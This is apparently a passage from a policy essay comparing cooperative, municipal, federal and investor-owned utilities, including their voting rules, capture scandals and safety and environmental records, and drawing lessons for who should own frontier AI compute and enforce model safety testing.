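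Both revolts began over money, which anyone can understand. When Randy Wilson campaigned in Kentucky on energy efficiency and solar power, voters had other concerns: "The only thing on their mind was that damned electric bill." Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151, but the cooperative soon banned proxies and tried the efficiency loans he had proposed. At a cooperative developer, a skipped safety test would not appear on members' bills, so they might learn of it only from a leak or a disaster. The bylaws could prevent this by requiring managers to publish test results, much as South Carolina now requires boards to publish their pay.

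### Votes for members of unequal size

Rural electric cooperatives formed among households and farms that wanted much the same thing, and Hansmann considers this one reason the cooperatives work. City customers are more varied, which he thinks helps explain why few cities have electric cooperatives. Data centres are now moving to the countryside, and they are very different customers from households and farms.

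Suppose that a 90-megawatt data centre joins a cooperative of 12,000 households that together use 15 megawatts. The data centre would use six sevenths of the power but have only one of 12,001 votes. Because cooperatives share out any surplus in proportion to purchases, it would also be entitled to six sevenths of the surplus. The households could vote to raise its rates and lower their own. If votes depended on use instead, the data centre would win every election and control the company that supplies the households' power.

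Some cooperatives count one vote for each meter, which unintentionally moves them closer to voting by use. Four people who share a meter share one vote, while a business with many meters may have many votes. Smith reports that members of another Tri-County Electric Cooperative, in Texas, have complained that this favours its horse farms and oil companies, although the bylaws allow each only one membership.

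Cooperatives have mostly used contracts to deal with data centres. South Carolina's cooperatives require customers of 20 megawatts or more to sign contracts of at least 15 years, pay in advance for new equipment and accept penalties for leaving early, according to Who's On The Move's *SC Electric Cooperatives Move to Shield Residents from Big-Tech Energy Costs*. *WY Cooperative Large Load Solutions* (2026) describes a separate programme for data centres of 25 megawatts or more at Basin Electric, a generation and transmission cooperative.

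Virginia has gone further by letting its cooperatives, since July 2025, set up subsidiaries that sell unregulated power to customers of 90 megawatts or more, according to CoBank, a lender to rural cooperatives. Rappahannock uses such companies to shield its 184,000 existing accounts from the financial risks of data centres, though the data centres still become members. James Tanneberger, who heads a telecommunications group with links to electric cooperatives, also plans to make data centres members and return any profit to them, according to Fierce Network's *Could electric co-ops profit from data center growth?*. The contracts protect households if a data centre leaves early, and can also protect the data centre from a majority that wants to overcharge it.

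A compute cooperative of AI developers would face the same problem from its first day. The table compares four ways of counting votes in a hypothetical cooperative where one large developer uses 60 per cent of the machines and twenty small developers use 2 per cent each.

| Voting rule | Large developer's share of votes | Small allies it needs to win | Small developers needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
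| One member, one vote | 5% | 10 | 11 |
| Votes by use | 60% | None | Impossible |
| Votes by use, with a cap of 30% for any member | 30% | 6 | 15 |
| A majority of members and a majority of use | Can block anything | 10 | Impossible |

If each member had one vote, the small developers could reserve machines for their own short jobs and leave the large developer waiting in the middle of a training run. The large developer would be paying 60 per cent of the rent, so it would probably leave, or never join. If votes depended on use, the large developer could put its own jobs first. The small developers would then be renting from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceXAI, and would have gained little from forming a cooperative.

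The voting rule would also affect safety. Suppose someone proposed requiring three months of testing for every very large model. The small developers don't train such models, so the requirement would slow down a rival but not them. They would have good reason to vote for it even if they cared little about safety, and equally good reason to exempt their own risky products. The requirement would pass easily if each member had one vote, but if votes were allocated by use, it would fail unless the large developer wanted it.

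Requiring both majorities would make a testing rule hard to pass without the large developer's consent, but also hard to repeal. The large developer would need ten of the others to agree to drop it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause without needing any other developer's permission. A member could still escape the rule, but only by leaving the cooperative and renting compute elsewhere.

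## Whether voters control public utilities

Voters in a public election cannot sign blank proxies over to the board, and their votes count however low the turnout. Nebraska's public power districts elect their directors under the same state law as other public offices, with the candidates on the same ballot. Such elections rule out much of what went wrong at the Rappahannock and Black Warrior cooperatives. But at many public utilities, voters can influence the board only through politicians, who have aims of their own.

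### From voter to manager

| Who picks the board | Examples | Chain of control |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Sacramento, Omaha | Voters, board, manager |
| Nobody, because the city council is the board | Many cities | Voters, council, manager |
| The mayor or council | Los Angeles, Jacksonville, Chattanooga | Voters, mayor and council, board, manager |
| The president, with the Senate's consent | Tennessee Valley Authority | Voters, president and Senate, board, manager |

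Directly elected boards give voters the most control. Sacramento's utility has seven directors, each from a separate district, and in 1989 its voters closed a nuclear plant that the board wanted to keep open. In Omaha, a 2013 change in state law cut the number of people a director represents from about 500,000 to about 100,000, so a challenger can now run a serious campaign without much money.

The mayor of Los Angeles appoints the five commissioners of the city's Department of Water and Power, so residents who are unhappy with the utility have to vote against a mayor they may like for other reasons. The city council must also approve the department's rates and large investments, so residents can't easily tell whom to blame for a bad decision.

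In Jacksonville, Florida, Lenny Curry became mayor in 2015 and replaced the whole board of JEA, the city's utility. In 2018 the new board put Aaron Zahn, an acquaintance of Curry's with no experience in the power industry, in charge. Zahn and other executives secretly prepared to sell JEA to private buyers and designed bonuses that would have paid the executives millions of dollars after a sale. The city council investigated the bonuses and uncovered the plan. The sale collapsed, the board fired Zahn, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Voters elect the council separately from the mayor, which helped because its members had no need to protect the mayor's appointees.

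Other appointed boards have done well. The board in Chattanooga has run a respected utility for decades, and in 2010 the utility became one of the first in the world to sell gigabit internet service.

Customers have much less control over the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The president nominates its nine part-time directors and the Senate confirms them. The whole country elects the president, and hardly anyone votes for a president because of TVA's rates. Since 1959 TVA has sold its own bonds, so it seldom needs money from Congress, and no regulator or court reviews its rates. A president can still intervene, as President Trump did in spring 2025 when he dismissed two directors and left the board without a quorum.

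The Bonneville Power Administration, which sells power from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest, has no elected board. However, Congress requires it to hold public hearings on its rates and consider the comments, and a federal regulator and an appeals court can review the rates. A public compute authority could similarly publish its testing conditions in draft, take comments from developers and bystanders, and let either group challenge the final version in court. This would give bystanders a formal say over a developer's safety for the first time.

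### Co-optation at the TVA

The sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the early Tennessee Valley Authority dealt with possible opponents through "co-optation", in which an organisation that fears for its survival brings outsiders into its decisions to win their support. Sometimes the outsiders get real power because they are strong enough to threaten the organisation, and sometimes they get only a visible role, which makes it look open without changing who decides.

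The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) needed local allies because private power companies and conservative politicians wanted to destroy it. It therefore ran its agricultural programmes with the Farm Bureaus and the agricultural extension services, which represented large farmers and local elites. Tenant farmers and sharecroppers, many of them Black, lost out. They lived in the valley too, but they could do little to help or harm the TVA in Washington.

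The TVA's treatment of its wholesale customers was closer to the second. Local utilities formed an association to discuss rates with the TVA. Erwin Hargrove, who wrote a history of the TVA's leadership, concluded that the agency welcomed the association's help in Washington "but only as a cheering section". The TVA also required cities buying its power to put appointed boards in charge of their utilities, because it feared that elected boards would bring politics into the business.

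A public compute authority would have similar reasons to please whoever could defend its budget. Its largest tenants would have lobbyists, and members of Congress with a data centre in their district would want the construction jobs. People who might suffer from a careless release would have neither lobbyists nor such allies in Congress. The authority could give them seats on an advisory council and still make decisions about testing privately with its tenants.

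### Prices before elections

If politicians use a public utility to win votes, its prices should fall before elections. *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?* (Boylan, 2018) tested this with data from 1990 to 2014 on 339 investor-owned and 691 municipal electric utilities in the United States. It did not include cooperatives. State commissions regulate the investor-owned utilities' prices, so the relevant election is the governor's for those utilities and the mayor's for municipal ones.

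Boylan also measured how readily prices followed costs, because slow adjustment is another common sign of political interference. The table gives the main results for both measures, with costs in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Investor-owned | Municipal |
|---|---|---|
| Price in an election year | 0.7% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Added chance of a rise in household prices when energy costs rise by 1¢ | 11 points | 6 points |
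| Added chance of a cut in household prices when energy costs fall by 1¢ | 8 points | 5 points |
| Added chance of a rise in business prices when energy costs rise by 1¢ | 37 points | 17 points |
| Added chance of a cut in business prices when energy costs fall by 1¢ | 40 points | 19 points |

Politics therefore affected prices at investor-owned companies at least as much as at municipal ones. The amounts are small, since 0.7 per cent of a $150 monthly bill is about a dollar. An earlier version of the study, *Is There a Deadweight Loss of Politics in Public Service Provision?*, looked only at municipal utilities and estimated the resulting loss to society at close to zero.

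The change in prices in election years differed greatly between states. Boylan used a survey of statehouse reporters to rank states by corruption. In Rhode Island, the most corrupt by this measure, the estimates imply that investor-owned companies' prices were about 2.6 per cent lower in years when the state elected a governor. In the least corrupt states, they were about 1 per cent higher. The gap between investor-owned and municipal utilities was statistically significant only in states with corruption scores above a threshold somewhat below the average.

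Municipal utilities did worse on costs, but Boylan doubts that politics is the only reason. Many are small, and a small utility may find it troublesome to revise its rates. Older data, from 1964 to 1979, show the same pattern on both measures. In those years, the election effect for investor-owned companies appeared only in states where the governor or another official, rather than voters, chose the regulators.

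Boylan argues that private ownership moves political control from the city to the state, because few cities can afford to regulate a large company. A city's voters tend to be more alike and better informed than a state's, and to know their officials, so a price cut just before an election is less likely to impress them.

If this explanation is right, municipal utilities benefited from being local, which would make their record harder to repeat with AI. A national developer would answer to a larger and more varied electorate than any state commission does. Suppose its new model is ready in September of an election year. Three more months of testing would delay the release until after the election, and officials who expected the model to be popular would want it released in October.

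### Money for the city

Municipal utilities often pay part of their revenue into the city's general budget. The Los Angeles department transfers about 8 per cent, which helps pay for public services and reduce the city's debt. These payments partly make up for the taxes an investor-owned company would owe. They also let a council raise money without a visible tax, since residents see only a higher electricity bill. Boylan cites two older studies in which cities with their own electric utilities collected less property tax per resident.

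A city that depended on this money would enforce safety conditions poorly. If a city owned the machines that Anthropic rents from SpaceX and transferred 8 per cent of the $3.1 billion monthly rent to its budget, it would receive almost $250 million a month. Evicting Anthropic for three months over a reckless release would cost the budget nearly $750 million if no other tenant moved in. The council would have to cut services or raise taxes to punish a release that mostly endangered people elsewhere.

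The city could reduce the conflict by putting the transfer into a reserve fund instead of spending it each year, but its council would face constant pressure to spend the reserve.

### Capture under each form of ownership

The worst recent scandal at a large municipal utility began in 2013, when the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power introduced billing software that overcharged many customers, one of whom received a $16,000 water bill. The city hired a lawyer, Paul Paradis, for its case against the software's supplier. Paradis was also helping to represent customers who were suing the city, which then settled with them on terms that a consumer group considered very favourable to the city. David Wright, the department's general manager from 2016 to 2019, took bribes from Paradis and in return helped a company Paradis ran win work without competitive bidding. Wright received a six-year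 prison sentence.

Commissioners, a council and a mayor all had some authority over Wright, and the city's voters could remove the mayor and council, but it was federal prosecutors who uncovered the bribery.

Private ownership does not prevent this kind of corruption. FirstEnergy, an investor-owned company in Ohio, wanted customers to subsidise two nuclear plants owned by a bankrupt subsidiary. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to a scheme in which it and the subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a non-profit group that Larry Householder, a state politician, secretly controlled. Householder used the money to help allies win seats and make him Speaker of the Ohio House. In 2019 he pushed through a law that would have charged electricity customers across the state about $1 billion for the plants, then spent more of the money to defeat a campaign for a referendum on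 it.

FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company owned by Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of the commission that regulates its rates. FirstEnergy agreed to a $230 million penalty. Householder received a 20-year prison sentence, and the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy.

Most political spending by utilities is legal. According to *Power Play*, a study of regulatory capture in the industry, electric utilities gave $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle. Researchers disagree about how much influence such donations buy.

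| Owner | Case | Who gained | Means | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Pedernales | The manager, directors and their relatives | Control of nominations | Members |
| A city | Los Angeles | The manager and a contractor | Bribes | Customers and the city |
| The federal government | TVA in the 1930s | Large farmers | A share in decisions, in return for political support | Tenant farmers and sharecroppers |
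| Shareholders | FirstEnergy | The company, until prosecutors acted | Secret payments to officials | Electricity customers across Ohio |

At Pedernales and in Los Angeles, managers exploited their own organisations, so giving the owners more control would have helped. FirstEnergy's managers used the company's money to control the government, and its shareholders stood to gain if the scheme stayed secret. More attentive shareholders might have objected only if they thought it was likely to fail.

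A publicly owned developer would have less need to bribe officials. The officials in charge of it might also write the safety rules, or work alongside those who do, and they would share the embarrassment if it failed an inspection. That would give them a reason to be lenient, and this form of capture involves no secret payments that a prosecutor could find.

In the three criminal cases, investigators from outside the utility acted when voters, members and shareholders had not. The federal government had authority over both Los Angeles and FirstEnergy. A federally owned developer would have no higher level of government to investigate it, and the president who appointed its board would also appoint the attorney general. Congress and the courts could still act, but Congress may be reluctant when the president's party controls it.

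### The Department of War and Anthropic

As a customer, the federal government already has a strong interest in how frontier models work. Its dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how it might behave as an owner.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two uses later at the centre of the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the defence department used the model or block a forbidden use.

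In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" term.

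The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The second option relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and would treat Anthropic as essential to national security.

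Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two different laws.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that the statute did not allow the designation. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and was still discussing the use of the company's newer Mythos model in sensitive work.

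A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it. But the California ruling rejected the much broader ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

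On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic argued the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the military's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

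### The government as owner

If the government had owned Anthropic and ordered the two limits removed, critics inside the company would have had less legal protection. The First Amendment protected Anthropic as a private critic, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that it does not protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. Managers who objected could have resigned, but the public might never have learned why.

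A government may refuse a safety test even when nobody in it is corrupt or vindictive. In the earlier model of one safety test, testing saved a national government $700 million and cost it $550 million, so it wanted the test, but that calculation left out military advantage. If officials also thought that three months' lead over China was worth more than $150 million, testing would cost more than it saved and they would refuse it.

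Public computing in the United States already has a strong military side. El Capitan, the California supercomputer, works mainly on nuclear weapons.

The dispute is only one case involving one administration, and the department was a customer, whose interests differ from an owner's. It wanted as few restrictions as possible on a product it was paying for. If it had owned the developer, it would also have taken the blame for accidents. Congress could put a public developer under a civilian agency and write limits on surveillance and weapons into its charter, which courts could then enforce against the president. A company's terms of use do not have the force of law. But Congress has not passed such limits, and a later Congress could repeal any that were passed.

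State or city ownership would avoid most of the military pressure, since states and cities don't equip armies. The developer would still be subject to the Defense Production Act, which applies to suppliers regardless of who owns them.

### Central control and private control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on what even democratic governments may do with AI. If a single government owned most frontier compute, the same officials could use it for surveillance, give their supporters cheap access and cut off critics. Private owners have at least a financial reason to serve people who oppose the government.

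The main reply is in Hegseth's remark about veto power. American voters chose the president, who chose the secretary, and they can replace both by replacing the president. They have no vote over Anthropic's trustees or Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. If one unelected company may decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, a company with worse judgement may do so too. Amodei partly agreed, writing that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies.

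Private control is also harder for the public to examine. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, described close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. It could sue for them because public-records laws cover the government. Those laws would also cover much of a publicly owned developer's records, though not its classified work. Executives may still try to evade the laws, as JEA's did in Florida.

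Anthropic's refusal shows that private ownership can achieve little against a determined government. By September the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth had said those suppliers raised no similar concerns, so the refusal probably changed which model the military used more than what it could use AI for. Still, it made the disagreement public, and two courts examined it.

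That depended on at least one important developer that the president could not dismiss. A public option would leave such developers in place, but a single national project would not. A government that wanted public compute for accountability would therefore have good reason to let others, including cities and cooperatives, own some frontier compute.

### What voters act on

Voters have recently shown that they will overrule the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

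Residents can see all of these harms or will find them on a bill. The results are weak evidence of whether the same people worry about an AI catastrophe, because the measures concerned construction and did not let them vote on how developers test models. Residents also gave up little by voting no. A town that turns away a data centre loses some tax revenue and jobs, but its residents can still use AI services that run elsewhere, whereas a vote to hold back a new model for three months would leave them without that model in the meantime.

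Earlier votes on electricity suggest that voters usually care most about cost. Sacramento's voters closed their nuclear plant mainly because it was expensive and unreliable. Wilson and Richardson observed in a 1985 essay on public power that governments had traditionally turned to public ownership to get lower prices. By the 1980s governments also wanted utilities to persuade customers to use less energy, an awkward task for an organisation whose owners mainly want it to be cheap. Officials who ran a public AI service would probably hear far more about its price than about its testing.

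The ballots could still affect safety indirectly. If enough towns refuse data centres, large sites will become scarcer and developers will find it harder to avoid a landlord's testing conditions. But the same voters might refuse a data centre that their own city wanted to build, and developers could move to countries where residents don't get a vote.

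## Safety and environmental records under different owners

No city or cooperative has owned a frontier developer, so there is no safety record to compare with those of investor-owned developers. But power plants, reactors and water systems have had several kinds of owner for decades, and federal agencies have recorded their violations and accidents. If public or member ownership made managers much more careful, facilities owned that way should have clearly better records. The differences are mostly small, and where there is a clear one, the public or cooperative owner usually has the worse record.

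### Air and water violations

The largest comparison covers two American laws that apply to both public and private facilities. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for each facility's size, past violations and US state, and for the income and ethnic makeup of its county.

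| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
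| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The gap is small in absolute terms. About 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals broke air rules in a typical year, so a 9 per cent higher likelihood under public ownership means roughly one extra violator for every hundred facilities. Being a major source of pollution raised the risk about four times as much as public ownership did.

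A water utility commits a monitoring violation when it fails to take samples on schedule, analyse them properly or report the results promptly. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better guide to the effect of ownership than health violations, which can result from river pollution that managers don't control. Monitoring violations are also the closest equivalent in the data to a developer skipping a safety test, and they show one of the widest gaps between public and private owners.

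Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A city and a private water company pay the same price for a new filter, but the company can recover the money from its customers, through a formal procedure if a commission sets its prices. The city's manager has to persuade elected officials to raise rates, and voters may punish those officials for it.

The city also faces weaker penalties for breaking the rules. A fine on a public utility falls on the same people the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Regulators may also sympathise with other public servants, or expect to lose if a public agency appeals to its political allies. The TVA made such an appeal over the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, and Congress exempted the dam after the TVA lost in court under the Endangered Species Act. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal,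 quoted by Konisky and Teodoro, concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

A public AI developer would fit this account well. If a regulator ordered three more months of testing, the developer would have to ask politicians for the money, and those politicians might find it easier to ask the regulator for an exemption than to provide it. An investor-owned developer could lobby too, but the officials it lobbied would not own it.

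Some of these results are fragile, including two of the three on punishment. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that public and private owners differed little, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed figures agree with theirs. Consistent with Konisky and Teodoro's results, a larger study of 17,900 community water systems from 1982 to 2015 found better compliance under private ownership, according to *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water* in the trade magazine Water Finance & Management. These findings are hard to apply to cooperatives because Konisky and Teodoro did not treat them as a separate group.

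Konisky also warned against reading the study as a case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. Privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI than air and water pollution, because the AI accidents that people fear most would be rare and very large, while violations of air and water rules are common. Around 2001, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent producers, which have to accept the wholesale market price. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

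Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at reactors that kept their owners. If, for example, incidents fell from 10 to 5 a year at the sold reactors and from 10 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer incidents a year. Something that affected the whole industry, such as better equipment, would probably explain the other three. This design removes the effect of any lasting differences between the reactors. Konisky and Teodoro could not do that because they mostly compared different facilities rather than the same facility under two owners.

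The reactors with new owners had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, a sign of malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because such events are rare, but safety had at least not worsened. Other researchers found that the same reactors were generating much more electricity.

Hausman thinks the cost of an outage explains both improvements. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $720,000 for each day it is shut down. An independent producer bears that loss itself, while a utility with regulated prices can usually pass much of it on to customers. The new owners therefore had a strong reason to prevent incidents that lead to long shutdowns.

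The improvement may be much smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) studied unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in a published comment. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors more dangerous either, so the policymakers' fears look mistaken.

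These studies mainly compare investor-owned companies with each other, since most of the sellers had shareholders, as did the buyers. The sales mainly changed who paid for an outage. Like a regulated utility, a city or a cooperative can pass that cost on to its customers. If Hausman's explanation is right, managers at cities and cooperatives may therefore have incentives more like those at regulated utilities than those at independent producers. Voters or members could compensate by watching the managers, but few do.

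Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumes that it rises and falls with smaller incidents. Hausman also cautions that limited liability weakens owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe, that an owner about to close a reactor might stop repairing it, and that the mechanism depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant.

The threat of a shutdown could work on an AI developer too. In the earlier example, investors refused a $300 million safety test because it would save them only $100 million. Suppose a regulator could take a developer's models offline after a serious near miss, at a cost of $2.5 billion in lost profit, and the test would cut the chance of a near miss from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. The test would then save investors another $250 million, or $350 million in total, so they would want it. If the regulator could act only after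 a disaster, which the test makes just one percentage point less likely, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion for investors to want the test.

A regulator can also require checks before a plant opens. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events, after controlling for many other differences. Reviews also tended to take longer when state governments took part. This is some of the closest evidence on whether it is worth waiting three more months before releasing a model, but it is only a correlation. The extra time may have exposed faults, or the reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways the study did not control for.

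### Storms

After Hurricane Irene and Superstorm Sandy left parts of the East Coast without power for days, newspapers called for cities to take over investor-owned utilities, assuming that a company seeking profit would spend too little on preparing for storms. *Power to the People* (Boylan, 2016) tested that assumption with a random sample of 241 investor-owned, 96 cooperative and 94 municipal utilities from 1999 to 2012.

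The newspapers were right that municipal utilities spent more on their lines (47 per cent more per mile), but municipal customers still lost more power. When a storm did damage equal to 1 per cent of local personal income, municipal utilities sold 1.85 per cent less electricity to households, or about 13 hours' worth in a month. Storms of that size had no measurable effect on household sales at investor-owned utilities. Boylan concludes that inefficiency at municipal utilities causes more outages than the profit motive does at investor-owned ones.

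An earlier version of the study, Boylan (2014), suggests another reason. Municipal utilities bury a smaller share of their lines, and overhead lines need regular tree trimming. High maintenance spending may therefore partly result from having more vulnerable lines. Investor-owned utilities may also have a financial reason to bury lines, because regulators usually let them earn a return on money they invest but not on tree-trimming expenses.

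Electricity sales are only an indirect measure of outages. Households also use less power when a storm destroys their homes or forces them to leave, and a monthly total can hide a short blackout. Still, the study is better evidence than the newspaper stories. *Investor-owned utilities may be better prepared to handle catastrophic weather* (2016), a summary from Boylan's university, reports Boylan's explanation that investor-owned utilities had most of the failures in those stories because they are much more common in the places the stories covered.

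Comparing AI developers by counting failures without counting customers would repeat the newspapers' mistake. Comparing safety budgets would be no better. A public developer might spend 47 per cent more on testing than its rivals and still miss more dangers, if its best testers had left for higher pay or if its thorough tests for old problems did not test well for new ones.

### Coal plants that stayed open

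Some harms build up slowly, without a newsworthy accident. Coal plants release carbon dioxide and other pollution throughout their working lives, and much of the harm falls on people who don't buy their power. In *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, Trachtman and Alder followed the plants running in 2002 to find out which owners closed them soonest.

| Owner | Coal capacity in 2002 | Coal capacity in 2022 | Fall |
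|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | 18 GW | 16 GW | 11% |
| Public utilities | 42 GW | 26 GW | 38% |
| Investor-owned utilities | 198 GW | 120 GW | 39% |
| Independent producers | 67 GW | 30 GW | 56% |

Cooperatives owned newer plants, which explains some of their delay. To make a fairer comparison, Trachtman and Alder scored each plant over the 20 years by adding up the share of its original capacity still running each year. A plant that never closed any capacity scores 20, and one that closed half after ten years scores 15. Cooperative plants scored 2.4 years higher on average than investor-owned ones. Adjusting for the plants' age and size, local incomes and state politics reduced the difference to 1.2 years. Public utilities and independent producers did not differ significantly from investor-owned utilities.

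The estimate for cooperatives is based on only 32 plants, and its margin of error runs from about a month to 2.4 years. The paper's plant counts for the four kinds of owner also add up to 47 fewer than its stated total of 479. So cooperatives probably closed plants later, but the size of the delay is very uncertain.

Trachtman and Alder suspect that cooperatives were slower because they rely heavily on debt and are exempt from many state rules. Long contracts can also tie local cooperatives to a wholesale supplier that runs on coal, even if their members would prefer cleaner power. Members may also care about their bills and ignore harm to outsiders, as customers who own a monopoly do in the model by Abrardi and colleagues. These explanations are hard to separate because they all predict that cooperatives will keep their coal plants.

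A newer and larger study, Davis and Weber's *Does Regulation Distort Exit Decisions?* (2025), puts more emphasis on competition. Davis and Weber followed 6,149 coal and gas generating units from 2010 to 2023 and compared independent producers with all other utilities, which they call regulated. In any given year, regulated units were 45 per cent less likely to close than similar units owned by independent producers, and they ran 8.4 years longer on average. The pattern was similar for investor-owned and public utilities, though Davis and Weber count cooperatives as public.

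Trachtman and Alder found no such advantage for independent producers after their adjustments. They studied fewer plants, left out gas and began eight years earlier, so the two results are not directly comparable. Davis and Weber's explanation, which resembles Hausman's, is that a utility can charge its customers for the losses on an uneconomic plant. An investor-owned utility may even earn a guaranteed return on the plant until it closes. Public utilities don't earn this return, but they may want to protect local jobs.

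The independent producers closed coal plants because cheap gas had made many of them unprofitable, not out of concern for public health. Cleaner air was a side effect. If coal had stayed cheaper than gas, they would have kept the plants open for the same financial reasons.

AI developers could face a similar decision if an old model turns out to be dangerous after millions of people already depend on it. An investor-owned developer would probably withdraw it quickly if a newer model earned more, and slowly if the old one was still profitable. A cooperative's members might want to keep it in either case, because they would have to change how they work.

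### Rancho Seco

Sacramento's experience with nuclear power shows what voters can do about a badly run plant they own, and how long it can take. In the 1960s, the city's municipal utility planned a reactor at Rancho Seco, about 25 miles southeast of the city, and voters overwhelmingly approved it in the hope of cheap, reliable power. This account comes from *Sacramento Turns Out Rancho Seco*, which Sabey wrote with help from people who campaigned against the plant. The reactor opened in 1974 at a cost of $342 million. Its designer also designed the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that partly melted down in 1979.

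Rancho Seco broke down on the day of its dedication and was out of service for 13 of its first 18 months. But in 1979 it ran at 74.5 per cent of capacity, which made it one of the country's most reliable reactors. The board considered closing it after the Three Mile Island accident but kept it open. Federal inspectors later found that the utility had put off maintenance to keep its operating costs low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utility Board Moves to Let Voters Decide Fate of Rancho Seco Plant*. One official compared the plant to "a car driven 150 thousand miles without a tune-up or oil-change". By 1985 it was producing a quarter of the power it was designed for.

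In the model by Hart and colleagues, private managers cut costs too far because they keep the savings. Sacramento's utility had no shareholders, but it still had a reason to skimp on maintenance, since customers who vote notice their bills long before worn equipment.

On 26 December 1985 a fault in the control circuits cooled the reactor so quickly that its core could have cracked, and radioactive steam escaped. Federal regulators ordered the plant to close that month, and it stayed closed for 27 months. The utility said it spent $400 million on improvements during that time, but half of this went on routine operating costs and only about $72 million on major improvements, most of which the regulators had required for safety. The utility also had four general managers in four years, and the plant had five managers.

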